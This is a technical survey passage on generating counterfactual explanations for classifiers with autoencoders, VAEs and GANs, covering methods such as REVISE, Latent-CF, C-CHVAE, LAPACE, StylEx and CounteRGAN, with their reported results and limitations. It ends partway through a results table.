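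The error is more useful as a penalty in the search than as a score, because the search compares the penalties of different changes. In this favourable case, noise adds ‖δ‖² for distance and γ‖δ‖² for reconstruction, while a change that the autoencoder reproduces perfectly adds only ‖δ‖². With γ = 100, the total penalty for noise is 101 times that for a perfectly reproduced change of the same size, which may explain the thicker strokes that Dhurandhar and colleagues saw. But the size of the change needed is inversely proportional to the classifier's sensitivity to it, and the penalty is proportional to the square of that size. If the classifier is more than about ten times as sensitive to noise as to real strokes (√101 ≈ 10), noise can still change the classification with a smaller total penalty.

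IM1 is a ratio of two reconstruction errors, so when δ is very small, it is close to the value for the unchanged x. For digits this should be a bad score, since a network trained only on 7s should reconstruct a 9 poorly. In practice, however, an adversarial attack can score about as well as a counterfactual method. On MNIST, Schut and colleagues reported an IM1 of 1.11 for an adversarial attack and 1.12 for the prototype method. One possible cause is a code so large that a network trained on one digit reconstructs the others nearly as well.

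IM1 also distinguishes poorly between classes that differ only in a small part of the input, such as faces with and without makeup, because most of the reconstruction error is common to both autoencoders. Suppose that an autoencoder trained on faces with makeup and another trained on faces without it both reconstruct the hair, background and skin with a squared error of 100, and that the areas with makeup add 2 for the better-suited network and 6 for the other. IM1 can then only range from 102/106 to 106/102, or from 0.96 to 1.04. The values of 0.98, 0.99 and 1.03 on CelebA-HQ are consistent with this.

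### Why remote points pass

The bound says nothing about large changes, and there the measure can fail in the opposite direction, by accepting points that are nowhere near the data. Let the data be points (t, t) with |t| ≤ 1, a short diagonal segment in the plane. A linear autoencoder with a single number as its code can reproduce them perfectly. It projects each input onto the diagonal:

AE(x₁, x₂) = ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (x₁ + x₂)/2)

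The squared error is (x₁ − x₂)²/2. The point (0.5, −0.5) is reconstructed as (0, 0), so its squared error is 0.5, and its nearest data point is about 0.7 away. The point (10, 10) is reconstructed unchanged, so its error is 0, although its nearest data point, (1, 1), is about 12.7 away. A penalty on this error therefore falls only on the first point, even though it is about 18 times closer to the data.

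The autoencoder has learned the whole diagonal line, while the data occupy only a short piece of it. The reconstruction error measures only how far a point is from the line, not where it lies along it. If a classifier changes its decision at x₁ + x₂ = 6, for example, a search can move up the diagonal to (3, 3) without any plausibility penalty. If the features were income and savings that rise together, this would be like advising an applicant to have a higher income and more savings than anyone in the data, in exactly the proportion the data follow.

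Bouman and Heskes prove that a fully trained linear autoencoder exactly reproduces every point on a flat surface through the data's main directions of variation. The surface has no edge, so some of these points are arbitrarily far from all the data. They argue that many non-linear networks behave similarly far from the data. The most common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Beyond the edge of the data, no further units switch on or off, so the network acts as a linear map there. In small experiments on two-dimensional data, they found that networks reconstructed some regions well outside the data almost perfectly. Networks built from sigmoid units, whose output levels off, extrapolated less but still had low errors in the gap between two clusters.

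They also found failures on images, using an autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 with a code of only two numbers. They searched for codes whose decoded images the autoencoder reproduced well. One such image shared features with these digits but was not recognisably any of them. Its reconstruction loss was 0.014, while the best-reproduced training digit had a loss of 8.47. A detector based on this error would have rated the image as more normal than every training digit. The code was too small for the network to have copied its input wholesale, which is another known way for autoencoders to fail.

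The failure didn't always occur. It depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. In some runs, a region of false reconstruction disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. Some low-error regions outside the data were harmless. One decoded into a steeply slanted 1, which is unusual but still a 1.

An obvious fix is to check the code as well as the reconstruction error. In the diagonal example, the data have codes between −1.4 and 1.4, while the code of (10, 10) is about 14. Duell and Fan's method does something like this, since its plausibility term comes from a VAE and combines reconstruction with how well the code fits the expected distribution. Bouman and Heskes caution that distance in the latent space isn't reliable either, because an anomaly can have a code close to those of normal data.

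Bouman and Heskes's other image experiment is a more worrying example of this for counterfactuals. In an autoencoder trained on 0s and 1s, they found a small region of very low error on the border between the two classes. An image decoded from this region mixed features of a 0 and a 1, and had a loss of 0.022, compared with 1.61 for the best-reproduced real digit. A search that turns a 0 into a 1 has to cross this border, and it can stop as soon as the predicted class changes. Bouman and Heskes recommend using gradient descent to search for such regions before relying on an autoencoder. A counterfactual search with a reconstruction penalty already does much the same, since it lowers the error by gradient descent while moving from one class towards another.

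## Searching the latent space of an autoencoder

With a reconstruction penalty, the search can still reach any point in input space, and if the classifier is sensitive enough to noise, adding noise still gives the lowest loss. A latent-space search adjusts a code z instead of the input, so every candidate is a decoder output G(z). If the code for an MNIST digit has 20 numbers, the search adjusts those instead of 784 pixel values. It can't add faint noise across the whole image unless the decoder can produce it.

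### xGEMs and REVISE

*xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) searches for the latent code z that minimises d(x, G(z)) + λ · ℓ(f(G(z)), y′). The paper illustrates this with data on a parabola, which a straight line divides into two classes. An adversarial search left the parabola on its way to the other class, while the latent search followed the curve.

They also used the method to look for bias in classifiers that label hair as black or blond. One classifier was trained on all the black-haired and blond faces in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and another only on black-haired men and blond women. They changed the hair colour of each face by latent search and used a separate classifier to check whether the apparent gender had changed too. The apparent gender changed for 17% of faces with the first classifier and 43% with the second. Among blond women, the shares were 5% and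 50%.

Since both searches used the same decoder, the difference between them is good evidence of bias in the second classifier. The absolute numbers are harder to interpret. Even with the first classifier, the search changed 46% of black-haired men into women. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so the decoder may have linked blond hair with female faces regardless of the classifier.

The same group's next method, REVISE, appeared in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019). It is meant for recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a better decision. Ideally, it would find the closest x′ that has the requested outcome and a density p(x′) above some threshold. Since nobody knows p, REVISE uses the decoder of a VAE in its place and minimises

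ℓ(f(G(z)), y′) + λ · d(x, G(z))

over the code z. It works as follows:

1. Encode the original input to get the starting code, z = E(x).
2. Decode z, run the classifier on G(z), and take a gradient step on z that lowers the sum above. The weights of all three networks stay fixed.
3. Repeat step 2 until the classifier gives G(z) the requested outcome.
4. Return x′ = G(z), with a list of the features that differ from x and by how much.

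Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on credit records, with a classifier that predicts who will default in the next month. They compared it with an earlier method for linear classifiers that tries to change as few features as possible. REVISE changed a median of nine features and the earlier method two. But for one client, the earlier method's two changes were a new marital status and a rise in the latest payment from 80 to 6,010. For the same client, REVISE changed seven features, for example cutting the months overdue from 12 to about 1. With a non-linear classifier, REVISE also produced an incoherent result, giving this client a latest bill larger than the largest bill of the past six months.

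The weight λ had little effect. When Joshi and colleagues varied it from 0.00001 to 10 for the linear classifier, the mean distance between x and x′ stayed between 3,607.4 and 3,607.9. The code moved by an average of only 0.007 at the lowest weight and 0.48 at the highest. Nearly all of the distance between x and x′ probably existed before the first step, because G(E(x)) is not an exact copy of x. If so, some of the nine changes may be reconstruction errors unrelated to the classifier's decision.

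### Why steps on the code suppress noise

Let L be the quantity that the search minimises, as a function of the candidate input, and let ∇ₓL be its gradient. Let J be the decoder's Jacobian at z, the matrix whose columns give the rate at which the output changes with each number in the code. For an MNIST code of 20 numbers, J has 784 rows and 20 columns. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀ∇ₓL, so a step of size η changes the code by

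Δz = −η Jᵀ∇ₓL

To first order, changing the code by Δz moves the output by JΔz. The candidate input therefore moves by

G(z + Δz) − G(z) ≈ −η J Jᵀ∇ₓL

A plain search in input space would have moved G(z) by −η∇ₓL, so the only difference is the factor J Jᵀ. The columns of J span the tangent space at G(z), which contains the directions that run along the learned manifold. J Jᵀ∇ₓL is always a combination of those columns, so the movement is tangent to the manifold. Jᵀ turns any part of the gradient perpendicular to the manifold into zero.

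For high-dimensional data, this can remove most of the gradient. On average, a random direction in 784 dimensions has 20/784, or about 2.6%, of its squared length in a given 20-dimensional tangent space. Classifier gradients are not random, but they may not be much better aligned with the manifold. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) studied attacks that use a generator to recover what a classifier's training data looked like. The classifier's gradients stayed poorly aligned with the generator's tangent space throughout the attack, even as the classifier's confidence in the target class rose.

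In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) explain why the perpendicular part tends to be noise. The classifier is trained only on data from the manifold, so training does not determine how its output should change in directions that lead off the manifold.

For example, the decoder G(z) = (z, z²) traces a parabola and has J = (1, 2z)ᵀ. At z = 1, the output is (1, 1) and J = (1, 2)ᵀ. Suppose the loss falls as the first coordinate rises, with ∇ₓL = (−1, 0), and the step size is 0.1. A plain search moves to (1.1, 1), which is off the curve, while the latent search raises z to 1.1 and stays on the curve at (1.1, 1.21). The first-order formula gives (1.1, 1.2), and its error of 0.01 is the square of the step size. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) proves more generally that, for generative models with a smooth inverse, gradient descent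 in latent space matches gradient descent on the data manifold, up to corrections proportional to the square of the step size.

The factor J Jᵀ also stretches the movement, by different amounts in different directions and places. At z = 3 on the parabola, J is (1, 6)ᵀ, and the same gradient moves the point about 2.7 times as far as at z = 1. The search therefore favours changes that the decoder produces with a small movement of the code, whether or not they matter most to the classifier. Multiplying the latent gradient by (JᵀJ)⁻¹ removes the stretching, because the input then moves by

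−η J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇ₓL

which is the ordinary perpendicular projection of the plain step onto the tangent space.

### Stray codes and steep boundaries

A search that stays on the learned manifold can still move the code to a region where the decoder had no training examples. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, extend the (JᵀJ)⁻¹ correction to address this. They use a VAE whose decoder outputs each value with an uncertainty designed to grow away from the training codes. Their correction shrinks the part of each step along which the uncertainty grows quickly, then rescales the step to a fixed length. This turns the search away from empty regions without shortening its steps in latent space.

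After 150 steps on census records, the average distance from the counterfactual to the nearest training case was 0.41 with ordinary latent steps and 0.05 with corrected steps. The corrected search was slower to change the decision. It had succeeded for 70% of people after 50 steps, compared with 99% for the ordinary search, but reached 97% by 150 steps.

*Play Like Champions* (2026), which generates feedback for players on how they could have won, uses a simpler remedy. It estimates the density of the codes of known winners and adds a term that pulls the search towards dense regions. Unlike Pegios and colleagues' correction, this also directs the search to the target class.

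The classifier can lead the search to an unconvincing image even when the code stays close to the training codes. In *Clarity*, Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022) ran REVISE on MNIST until the classifier was at least 99% sure of the target class. The images were generally less noisy than those from a search over pixels, but some were unconvincing, including one meant to change a 5 into a 1 that didn't look like any digit.

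To find out why, Theobald and colleagues drew straight lines in latent space between digits of different classes and plotted the classifier's output along them. The probability of the target class often jumped from almost 0 to almost 1 over a very short distance. They argue that a VAE gives most of the latent space to realistic digits and compresses the unrealistic images between classes into thin layers. A classifier trained on pixels can put its boundary anywhere in such a layer. The search then reaches 99% confidence and stops before it gets to a realistic member of the target class, so requiring higher confidence hardly helps.

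Averaging the losses of 50 classifiers made little difference. Theobald and colleagues got better images by training new classifiers directly on the codes. The outputs of these new classifiers changed more gradually, but the new classifiers replace the original one, so the method can't explain a classifier that is already in use.

### Latent-CF

Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) proposed a simpler latent search, *Latent-CF*, as a baseline for other methods. It uses an ordinary autoencoder. The search starts at E(x), takes gradient steps that bring f(G(z)) closer to a chosen probability, here 0.5, and stops when the difference is small enough. Because there is no distance term, only the starting point and the early stop keep x′ near x.

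The researchers, who worked at the bank Capital One, tried it on loans from the online lender Lending Club. The classifier used six features to predict whether a borrower would default. For their first example, the results were:

| | Original | Plain search | Prototypes | Latent-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of default | 94.6% | 50.0% | 35.4% | 48.5% |
| Credit score | 589 | 654 | 651 | 656 |
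| Loan amount | $22,000 | $13,300 | $22,000 | $12,600 |
| Interest rate (%) | 9.2 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 11.3 |
| Annual income | $51,000 | $79,500 | $85,600 | $52,300 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 18.8 | 12.4 | 18.9 | 12.7 |
| Term (months) | 60 | 60 | 36 | 60 |

Latent-CF gets the applicant past the threshold with almost the same income, while the other two methods require income to rise by more than half. Oddly, its counterfactual raises the interest rate by about two points, even though one would expect a lower rate on a smaller loan to someone with a better credit score.

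The rise in the rate probably comes from the autoencoder, either because its code ties the rate to other features or because it copied the original rate badly to begin with. The classifier doesn't seem to be the cause, since the plain search follows its gradient directly and lowered the rate. This loan is not typical, since Latent-CF lowered the rate by 6% on average across 1,000 customers. But the average size of the change, in either direction, was 26%, so large rises must have been fairly common.

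The result is also of limited use as advice. Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, distinguish features that people can change directly from those, such as a credit score, that change only as a result of something else. The applicant can ask for $12,600 instead of $22,000, but cannot directly raise a score from 589 to 656. An autoencoder learns which values occur together and has no information about which ones the applicant controls.

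Balasubramanian and colleagues also compared methods on MNIST, turning 4s into 9s and 9s into 4s. They computed an in-distribution score by estimating the density of each pixel's values among images of the target class, looking up the density at the counterfactual's value, and averaging over all pixels. Higher scores are better.

| Method | In-distribution score | Pixels changed | Time (seconds) |
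|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 0.1048 | 96.9% | 0.3 |
| Plain search, values clipped to the valid range | 0.1121 | 60.0% | 0.4 |
| Plain search, weighted L1 distance | 0.1314 | 46.5% | 0.4 |
| Prototypes | 0.1294 | 15.5% | 7.3 |
| Latent-CF | 0.1326 | 29.7% | 1.4 |
| Latent-CF with a VAE | 0.1332 | 29.4% | 1.3 |

The latent searches ranked first, but only narrowly. Latent-CF improved on the plain search by 0.0278, while the weighted L1 distance alone, without an autoencoder, improved on it by 0.0266. This distance, which Wachter and colleagues recommended in 2017, divides each feature by its median absolute deviation. The weights discourage changes to pixels that hardly vary between images, such as those near the edges, and that may be enough to get a good score.

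The score also checks features one at a time, so it doesn't test knowledge of how they go together, which is what an autoencoder is supposed to contribute. If credit scores of 656 and interest rates of 11.3% are both common among borrowers who repay, the combination scores well even if hardly anyone has both. Similarly, the best-scoring image takes the most common value for each pixel separately, which for handwritten digits could mean a black rectangle with a few bright spots.

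The images are better evidence. The plain searches scattered small changes over most of the picture, while Latent-CF changed pixels around the digit and left the background clean. On the loan data, Latent-CF had the highest in-distribution score, 0.0431, against 0.0407 for the prototype method and 0.0387 for each plain search. It was also faster than the prototype method on both data sets, though Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that automatic differentiation gave their method an advantage. Using a VAE instead of an ordinary autoencoder helped little or not at all.

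*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies the same kind of update, again without a distance term, to any generative model that can encode an image as a short code.

### Sampling instead of gradients

REVISE and Latent-CF both need the classifier's gradient, which rules out random forests and any model that outsiders can only query. C-CHVAE, from *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019), replaces the gradient steps with random sampling. It draws codes z̃ from a thin shell around the original's code,

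r ≤ ‖z̃ − E(x)‖ ≤ r + Δr

decodes them, and runs the classifier on each result. If none has the requested outcome, it increases r by Δr and tries again. Once some do, it returns the one whose code is closest to E(x). If the search leaves the range of the training codes first, it reports that no counterfactual is consistent with the data. A gradient search has no such stopping rule unless someone adds one.

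The method also needs no measure of distance between inputs, which is convenient for tables that mix numbers with categories. It is hard to say how far a nurse is from an electrician, or how that distance compares with a £5,000 difference in income. C-CHVAE uses the distance between codes instead, so the encoder determines which inputs count as close. A short distance in latent space does not necessarily mean a small change in the features.

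In a test on artificial data with three clusters, the classifier's output depended only on whether the second coordinate was above 6. Two existing methods changed only that coordinate, which moved points from one cluster into a corner of the plane with no data. Most of C-CHVAE's counterfactuals landed inside a real cluster. On two sets of credit records, C-CHVAE also produced fewer outliers than the three methods it was compared with, by up to 20 percentage points on one set.

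Pawelczyk and colleagues measured the difficulty of a change in percentiles. Raising a monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000, for example, might move someone from the 40th percentile to the 95th, a shift of 55. On one data set, C-CHVAE's counterfactuals required larger shifts than those of the other methods, both in total and for the most affected feature. On the other data set, C-CHVAE's largest single shift tended to be higher. This is the usual trade-off between plausibility and proximity, measured in units that an applicant might understand.

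Random sampling also becomes inefficient as codes get longer. In a latent space of 100 dimensions, a random step typically has only a tenth of its length in any particular direction, so most samples hardly move towards the target class. This is much less of a problem for a credit table with ten features.

Pawelczyk and colleagues later compared counterfactuals with adversarial examples and proved that if C-CHVAE holds no features fixed, its objective is the same as that of an existing attack called natural adversarial examples. The attack searches a GAN's latent space for the nearest code whose output changes the classifier's decision. Restricting the search to a learned manifold therefore doesn't guarantee that the result is an explanation rather than an attack. Both methods will accept an image that people still read as a 5 and the classifier labels as a 3, if the decoder produces one.

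Categorical features cause a further problem for latent searches, because a decoder outputs continuous numbers that must be converted into valid categories. *TABCF* (2024) found that rounding after each step, the usual practice in REVISE, C-CHVAE and similar methods, biases which types of feature change. For example, if a step moves a yes-or-no feature from 0 to 0.3, rounding cancels the change, while a small change in income survives. Latent-CF showed a similar pattern on the loan data. It changed all five numerical features for every customer but never switched the loan term between 36 and 60 months, although the paper attributes this to the dominant role of the credit score and to how the autoencoder separates the two terms.

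### Holding age and other attributes fixed

A decoder normally produces every feature at once, so a search for a better credit decision may also change the applicant's age. Resetting the age afterwards may leave the other features inconsistent with it. For example, a 22-year-old could end up with the 25-year credit history of a 50-year-old.

A conditional VAE avoids this by treating the fixed attributes as a separate input. Write x = (x_fixed, x_free). The encoder and decoder both receive x_fixed during training, and the decoder learns to produce only x_free. The search changes z as before, while the candidate is always

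x′ = (x_fixed, G(z, x_fixed))

The applicant's age cannot change, and the decoder fills in the remaining features with values typical of people that age. C-CHVAE holds age and number of dependents fixed in this way in one of its credit data sets. Joshi and colleagues used a similar model with REVISE on medical records of twins, fixing the child's sex and month of birth.

The approach can fail when the fixed attributes largely determine the rest. If nearly everyone aged 22 has a short credit history, the decoder will produce almost nothing else for that age, and there may be no code that leads to approval. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) found that C-CHVAE failed on some tasks for this reason. It adds that relationships between fixed and changeable features are often discriminatory. If women in the data earn less than men with the same qualifications, a model conditioned on sex will learn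 this, and its counterfactuals for women may leave out the higher salaries that are common in those for men.

The designer also has to choose the fixed attributes before training, so an applicant who can't change jobs, for instance, would need a new model or a constraint on the search.

### Paths to class centres

The VAEs in REVISE and C-CHVAE learn from the inputs alone, so their training does not arrange the latent codes by class. *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* criticises this as a possible cause of poor counterfactuals. In *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025) build the classes into the latent space, so they no longer need to search it.

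Their VAE assigns each class its own group of Gaussian clusters, five per class in the main experiments. It trains on the labels that the classifier predicts, not the true ones, so that the clusters reflect the classifier's decisions. To explain a decision, their method, LAPACE, encodes the input and draws a straight line from its code to the centre z_c of each cluster in the target class:

z(τ) = (1 − τ) · E(x) + τ · z_c, for τ from 0 to 1

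The method decodes points along each line and checks them with the classifier. The first point with the requested outcome is the closest counterfactual on that line, and the last is the decoded centre. An applicant can choose between a small change that is barely enough for approval and a larger one that would make them resemble a typical approved applicant. The method works with any classifier and needs no gradients or separate search for each applicant.

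Jiang and colleagues tested LAPACE on four data sets, each with a random forest and a neural network. Its counterfactuals were the most plausible in all eight combinations, as measured by the Local Outlier Factor, but methods that start from the nearest real case usually stayed closer to the original. The decoded centres also kept their class in every test with retrained classifiers. The first points on the paths were less reliable, as expected so close to the decision boundary.

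The centres are stable under small changes to the input, but only because they don't depend on the input. Every rejected applicant gets the same five profiles, which describe a typical good borrower according to the classifier and contain no information about why it rejected a particular applicant. Earlier points on a path are more specific to the applicant but less robust, and robustness is the method's main attraction.

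Another drawback is that each classifier needs its own VAE, whereas REVISE can use one VAE for every classifier on the same data. Someone also has to check that the classifier assigns the decoded centres to the right classes, since otherwise a path may end without a valid counterfactual. All the centres passed in the experiments.

The VAE also had difficulty with categorical features. Jiang and colleagues trained new random forests, some on real data and others on data generated by the VAE, and compared their accuracy on real cases. On the two data sets with only numerical features, training on generated data lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points. On census records, where seven of the 13 features are categorical, it lowered accuracy by about 13 points.

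LAPACE can also enforce limits on individual features while it follows a path. If a decoded point breaks a limit, gradient steps through the decoder adjust its code until the point complies. In tests with five random limits per person, this always left at least one valid counterfactual. Overwriting the offending values after decoding did too, so the experiment doesn't show a benefit from adjusting the code. The tests used only the two purely numerical data sets and checked only whether a result was valid and within the limits. Adjusting the code should help keep the changed values consistent with the other features, but the tests did not measure this.

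## Generative adversarial networks as a source of counterfactuals

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained to fool a discriminator rather than to reproduce its inputs, so its images are usually sharper than those of the autoencoders above. This makes GANs attractive for photographs and medical scans, where a fine detail can determine the class. Most of the designs below date from 2019 to 2022, before diffusion models became the usual choice.

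The sharper images come at a cost. Training a VAE maximises a lower bound on the density of the training data, so the trained model can give at least a rough estimate of how probable a counterfactual is. A GAN only produces samples. The discriminator doesn't fill this gap, because for a given generator the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + p_G(x))

where p is the density of real inputs and p_G that of generated ones. If the generator is perfect, the two densities are equal and D* is 1/2 everywhere, for an ordinary face as much as for a very rare one. The discriminator therefore can't enforce a density threshold such as p(x′) ≥ γ.

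### GAN inversion

Since a standard GAN has no encoder, explaining the decision on a particular image first requires GAN inversion, the search for a code whose output reproduces that image:

z* = argmin_z ℓ(x, G(z))

Here ℓ is a distance between images, such as the squared difference between pixels. Creswell and Bharath (2018), in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, also used the remaining error at z* to find out which features of a data set a trained GAN can reproduce.

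*GAN Inversion* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways to find the code z from which a generator can reconstruct a given image. The first trains an encoder for the finished generator. This is fast, but the reconstructed face sometimes looks like a different person. The second adjusts z by gradient descent for each image, which gives better reconstructions but takes much longer and depends heavily on the starting code. The third is a hybrid that uses an encoder to choose the starting code and then refines it.

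The choice of latent space also affects inversion. StyleGAN, a widely used family of image generators, first converts z into a vector of 512 numbers that controls all its layers. Many inversion methods give each of the 18 layers its own vector, so they have 9,216 numbers to adjust. *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (2023) notes that a larger space makes the reconstruction more accurate but weakens the link between the latent code and what the GAN has learned. A direction that adds a smile to generated faces may then change an inverted face in some other way.

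Inversion error is a more serious problem for explanations than for photo editing. If the counterfactual is x′ = G(z′), then

x′ − x = [G(z′) − G(z*)] + [G(z*) − x]

The first bracket is the change the search made to alter the decision, and the second is inversion error. Suppose a classifier labels a man as old, inversion removes his glasses, and the search then removes his grey hair. Anyone who compares x with x′ will conclude that both affected the decision. Losing the glasses may change the label by itself, in which case the search stops at once and the whole explanation is inversion error. Comparing x′ with G(z*) would isolate the first bracket, but it would explain the decision on G(z*) rather than on x.

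The next three designs avoid inverting a trained GAN. Progressive Exaggeration and StylEx train an encoder together with the generator, and CounteRGAN gives x to the generator directly.

### Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, trained a generator to produce a version of an image with any requested classifier score. A user can raise the score in steps and watch a face grow older, or a heart grow larger in a chest X-ray. The method is for classifiers with two classes, and f(x) here is the probability of one of them. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and gives the generator the requested bin c′ along with the code of the image:

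x′ = G(E(x), c′)

Training combines four losses:

- **Adversarial loss.** The discriminator receives each image with a bin number, and real images come with the bin that f assigns to them. To do well, x′ has to look like the real images in bin c′, and not just like any real image.
- **Classifier loss.** If p is the requested probability and q = f(x′), this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). It is zero only when f gives x′ the requested score.
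- **Reconstruction loss**, ‖x − G(E(x), c₀)‖₁, where c₀ is the bin of the original. A request for the score that x already has should return x.
- **Cycle loss**, ‖x − G(E(x′), c₀)‖₁. Encoding the counterfactual and requesting the original score should also return x.

The last two losses have a weight of 100 and the others a weight of 1. Training requires the classifier's gradient, but afterwards generating each counterfactual takes only one pass through the encoder and generator.

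Singla and colleagues compared the method with xGEMs, the VAE-based latent search. They measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features a standard network extracts from real and generated images. Lower values are better. For faces, they also used a face-recognition network to check whether x and x′ showed the same person.

| Classifier | FID, xGEMs | FID, Progressive Exaggeration | Same person, xGEMs | Same person, Progressive Exaggeration |
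|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 106.3 | 35.8 | 0.0% | 85.3% |
| Young | 117.9 | 53.4 | 0.0% | 72.2% |
| Enlarged heart | 326.3 | 58.1 | – | – |

The VAE's blur explains much of this gap, but the comparison may also be unfair, because the researchers extended an existing VAE from 64 × 64 to 128 × 128 pixels and left its other settings at their defaults.

On the X-rays, the generator preserved the shape and size of the lungs but had trouble with finer anatomy such as the collarbones. The heart grew as the requested score rose, as it should. At the 1% level, generated healthy hearts did not differ significantly in size from real healthy ones, but generated enlarged hearts differed from real enlarged ones.

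The researchers also tested the images with crowd workers, taking the majority of eight votes on each question. They correctly judged which of two generated faces was younger in 83.5% of cases, and which was smiling more in 77.5%. When asked which of four attributes was changing, the workers were right 99% of the time for smiles but only 50% for bangs.

A further test used a classifier trained on data in which every smiling face was male. According to a separate gender classifier, 12% of the counterfactuals that added a smile also changed the person's gender, as did 35% of those that removed one. For an unbiased classifier, the figures were 7% and 8%. The workers chose "smile and gender" over "smile" for only 12.5% of the biased classifier's explanations, and for none of the unbiased classifier's. Someone looking at a single explanation would therefore probably miss the bias.

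*DISSECT* (2021) points out that the method finds only one way to change a decision. If wrinkles and glasses both make a face look old to the classifier, the series of images may change them together, so a viewer can't tell how much each contributes.

### StylEx

StylEx, which researchers at Google introduced in *Explaining in Style* (2021), shows such attributes one at a time. It builds on StyleGAN2, in which numbers called style coordinates control the features in each layer. Earlier work had found that a single coordinate often controls one recognisable attribute. However, a GAN trained only on images may have no coordinate for the details that a particular classifier uses.

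StylEx therefore includes the classifier in the training. The generator receives the code of an image and the classifier's output, and produces the reconstruction x̂ = G(E(x), f(x)). To the usual StyleGAN2 losses, the method adds

L_rec = ‖x̂ − x‖₁ + LPIPS(x̂, x) + ‖E(x̂) − E(x)‖₁

L_cls = KL(f(x̂) ‖ f(x))

where LPIPS is a perceptual distance, which compares features extracted by a network instead of pixels. Training produces only reconstructions and no counterfactuals. The term L_cls penalises a reconstruction that f scores differently from the original. This limits the worst kind of inversion error, the kind that changes the decision before the search begins.

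A procedure called AttFind then looks for the coordinates that affect the classifier:

1. Take a set of images that f does not assign to class y. In each image, move every style coordinate up and down, one at a time, and record how the score for y changes.
2. Average these changes over the images. Ignore any coordinate that raises the score in both directions, and select the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
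3. Remove the images on which this coordinate had a large effect, and repeat with the rest until none are left or the list is long enough.

Because of the third step, later coordinates cover images that the earlier ones did not explain. To explain one image, StylEx either lists the coordinates with the largest effects on it or changes them one after another until the classifier's decision changes. For one diseased leaf, no single attribute was enough to change the classification to healthy, but three together were.

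The researchers compared StylEx with an earlier method by Wu and colleagues, which takes an ordinary StyleGAN2 and picks the coordinates whose values differ most between classes. In the first of two user studies, participants watched two animations of one attribute and then picked which of two further animations showed the same attribute, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A separate experiment without participants measured how often changing up to ten coordinates flipped the classifier's decision on 1,000 images.

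| Classifier | Recognised, StylEx | Recognised, Wu et al. | Flipped, StylEx | Flipped, StylEx without classifier in training | Flipped, Wu et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96.0% | 78.3% | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Perceived age | 98.3% | 85.0% | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 93.3% | 65.0% | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Wild cats | – | – | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 91.6% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
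| Retinal disease | – | – | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the second study, other participants described each change in one to four words. They all used the word "glasses" for the age classifier's top attribute. For every StylEx coordinate but one, all the descriptions shared a word, while this was true of fewer than half of the earlier method's coordinates. The study covered only faces, cats and dogs because the researchers wanted images that laypeople could easily describe.

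The studies are good evidence that people can recognise and name the attributes, but they did not test whether people understood the classifier better afterwards. Recognising an attribute also does not show that it strongly affects the classifier's decisions. On the leaf images, participants recognised the two methods' attributes about equally well, but those of the earlier method flipped only 14.6% of decisions.

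Including the classifier in the training made a very large difference for retinas but almost none for faces. A generator trained without the classifier produced only retinas that the classifier labelled healthy, so no combination of coordinates could show the disease. The figure for cats and dogs is low because the two animals differ in many ways at once. With 40 coordinates instead of ten, StylEx changed the classifier's decision on 94% of those images.

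### CounteRGAN

Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues (2020), in *CounteRGAN*, did without a latent code. Their generator takes x and outputs only the difference to be added:

x′ = x + G(x)

Let f_t be the probability that f gives to the target class t. The discriminator maximises, and the generator minimises,

𝔼[log D(x)] + 𝔼[log(1 − D(x′))] + 𝔼[log(1 − f_t(x′))] + α‖G(x)‖₁ + β‖G(x)‖²

With only the first two terms, the generator could output zero, since x is already real. The third term forces a change towards the target class. The last two terms directly penalise the distance between x′ and x, because G(x) is x′ − x. There is no inversion error, and any pixel to which the generator adds zero keeps its exact value.

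Producing only the difference also helps against mode collapse, in which a generator gives much the same output for every input. When Nemirovsky and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN to turn any digit into a 4, it produced the same 4 each time. A generator that adds the same difference to every input still produces varied results, because the inputs vary.

A second version works without the classifier's gradient. It drops the third term and weights each real input by f_t(x) in the first term, so the discriminator learns mostly from real inputs that f assigns to the target class. Nemirovsky and colleagues prove that, without the size penalties, this version's counterfactuals converge to a distribution proportional to f_t(x)p(x). This training never runs f on a generated input, so it can't directly reward the generator for finding adversarial noise.

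Both versions were tested on 10,000 MNIST digits, with 4 as the target. The plain search and the prototype method estimated the gradient when it was unavailable.

| Access to gradient | Method | Gain in target probability | Reconstruction error | Total change in pixels | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Plain search | 0.83 | 4.56 | 20.6 | 4.1 |
| Yes | Prototypes | 0.43 | 4.58 | 54.2 | 5.4 |
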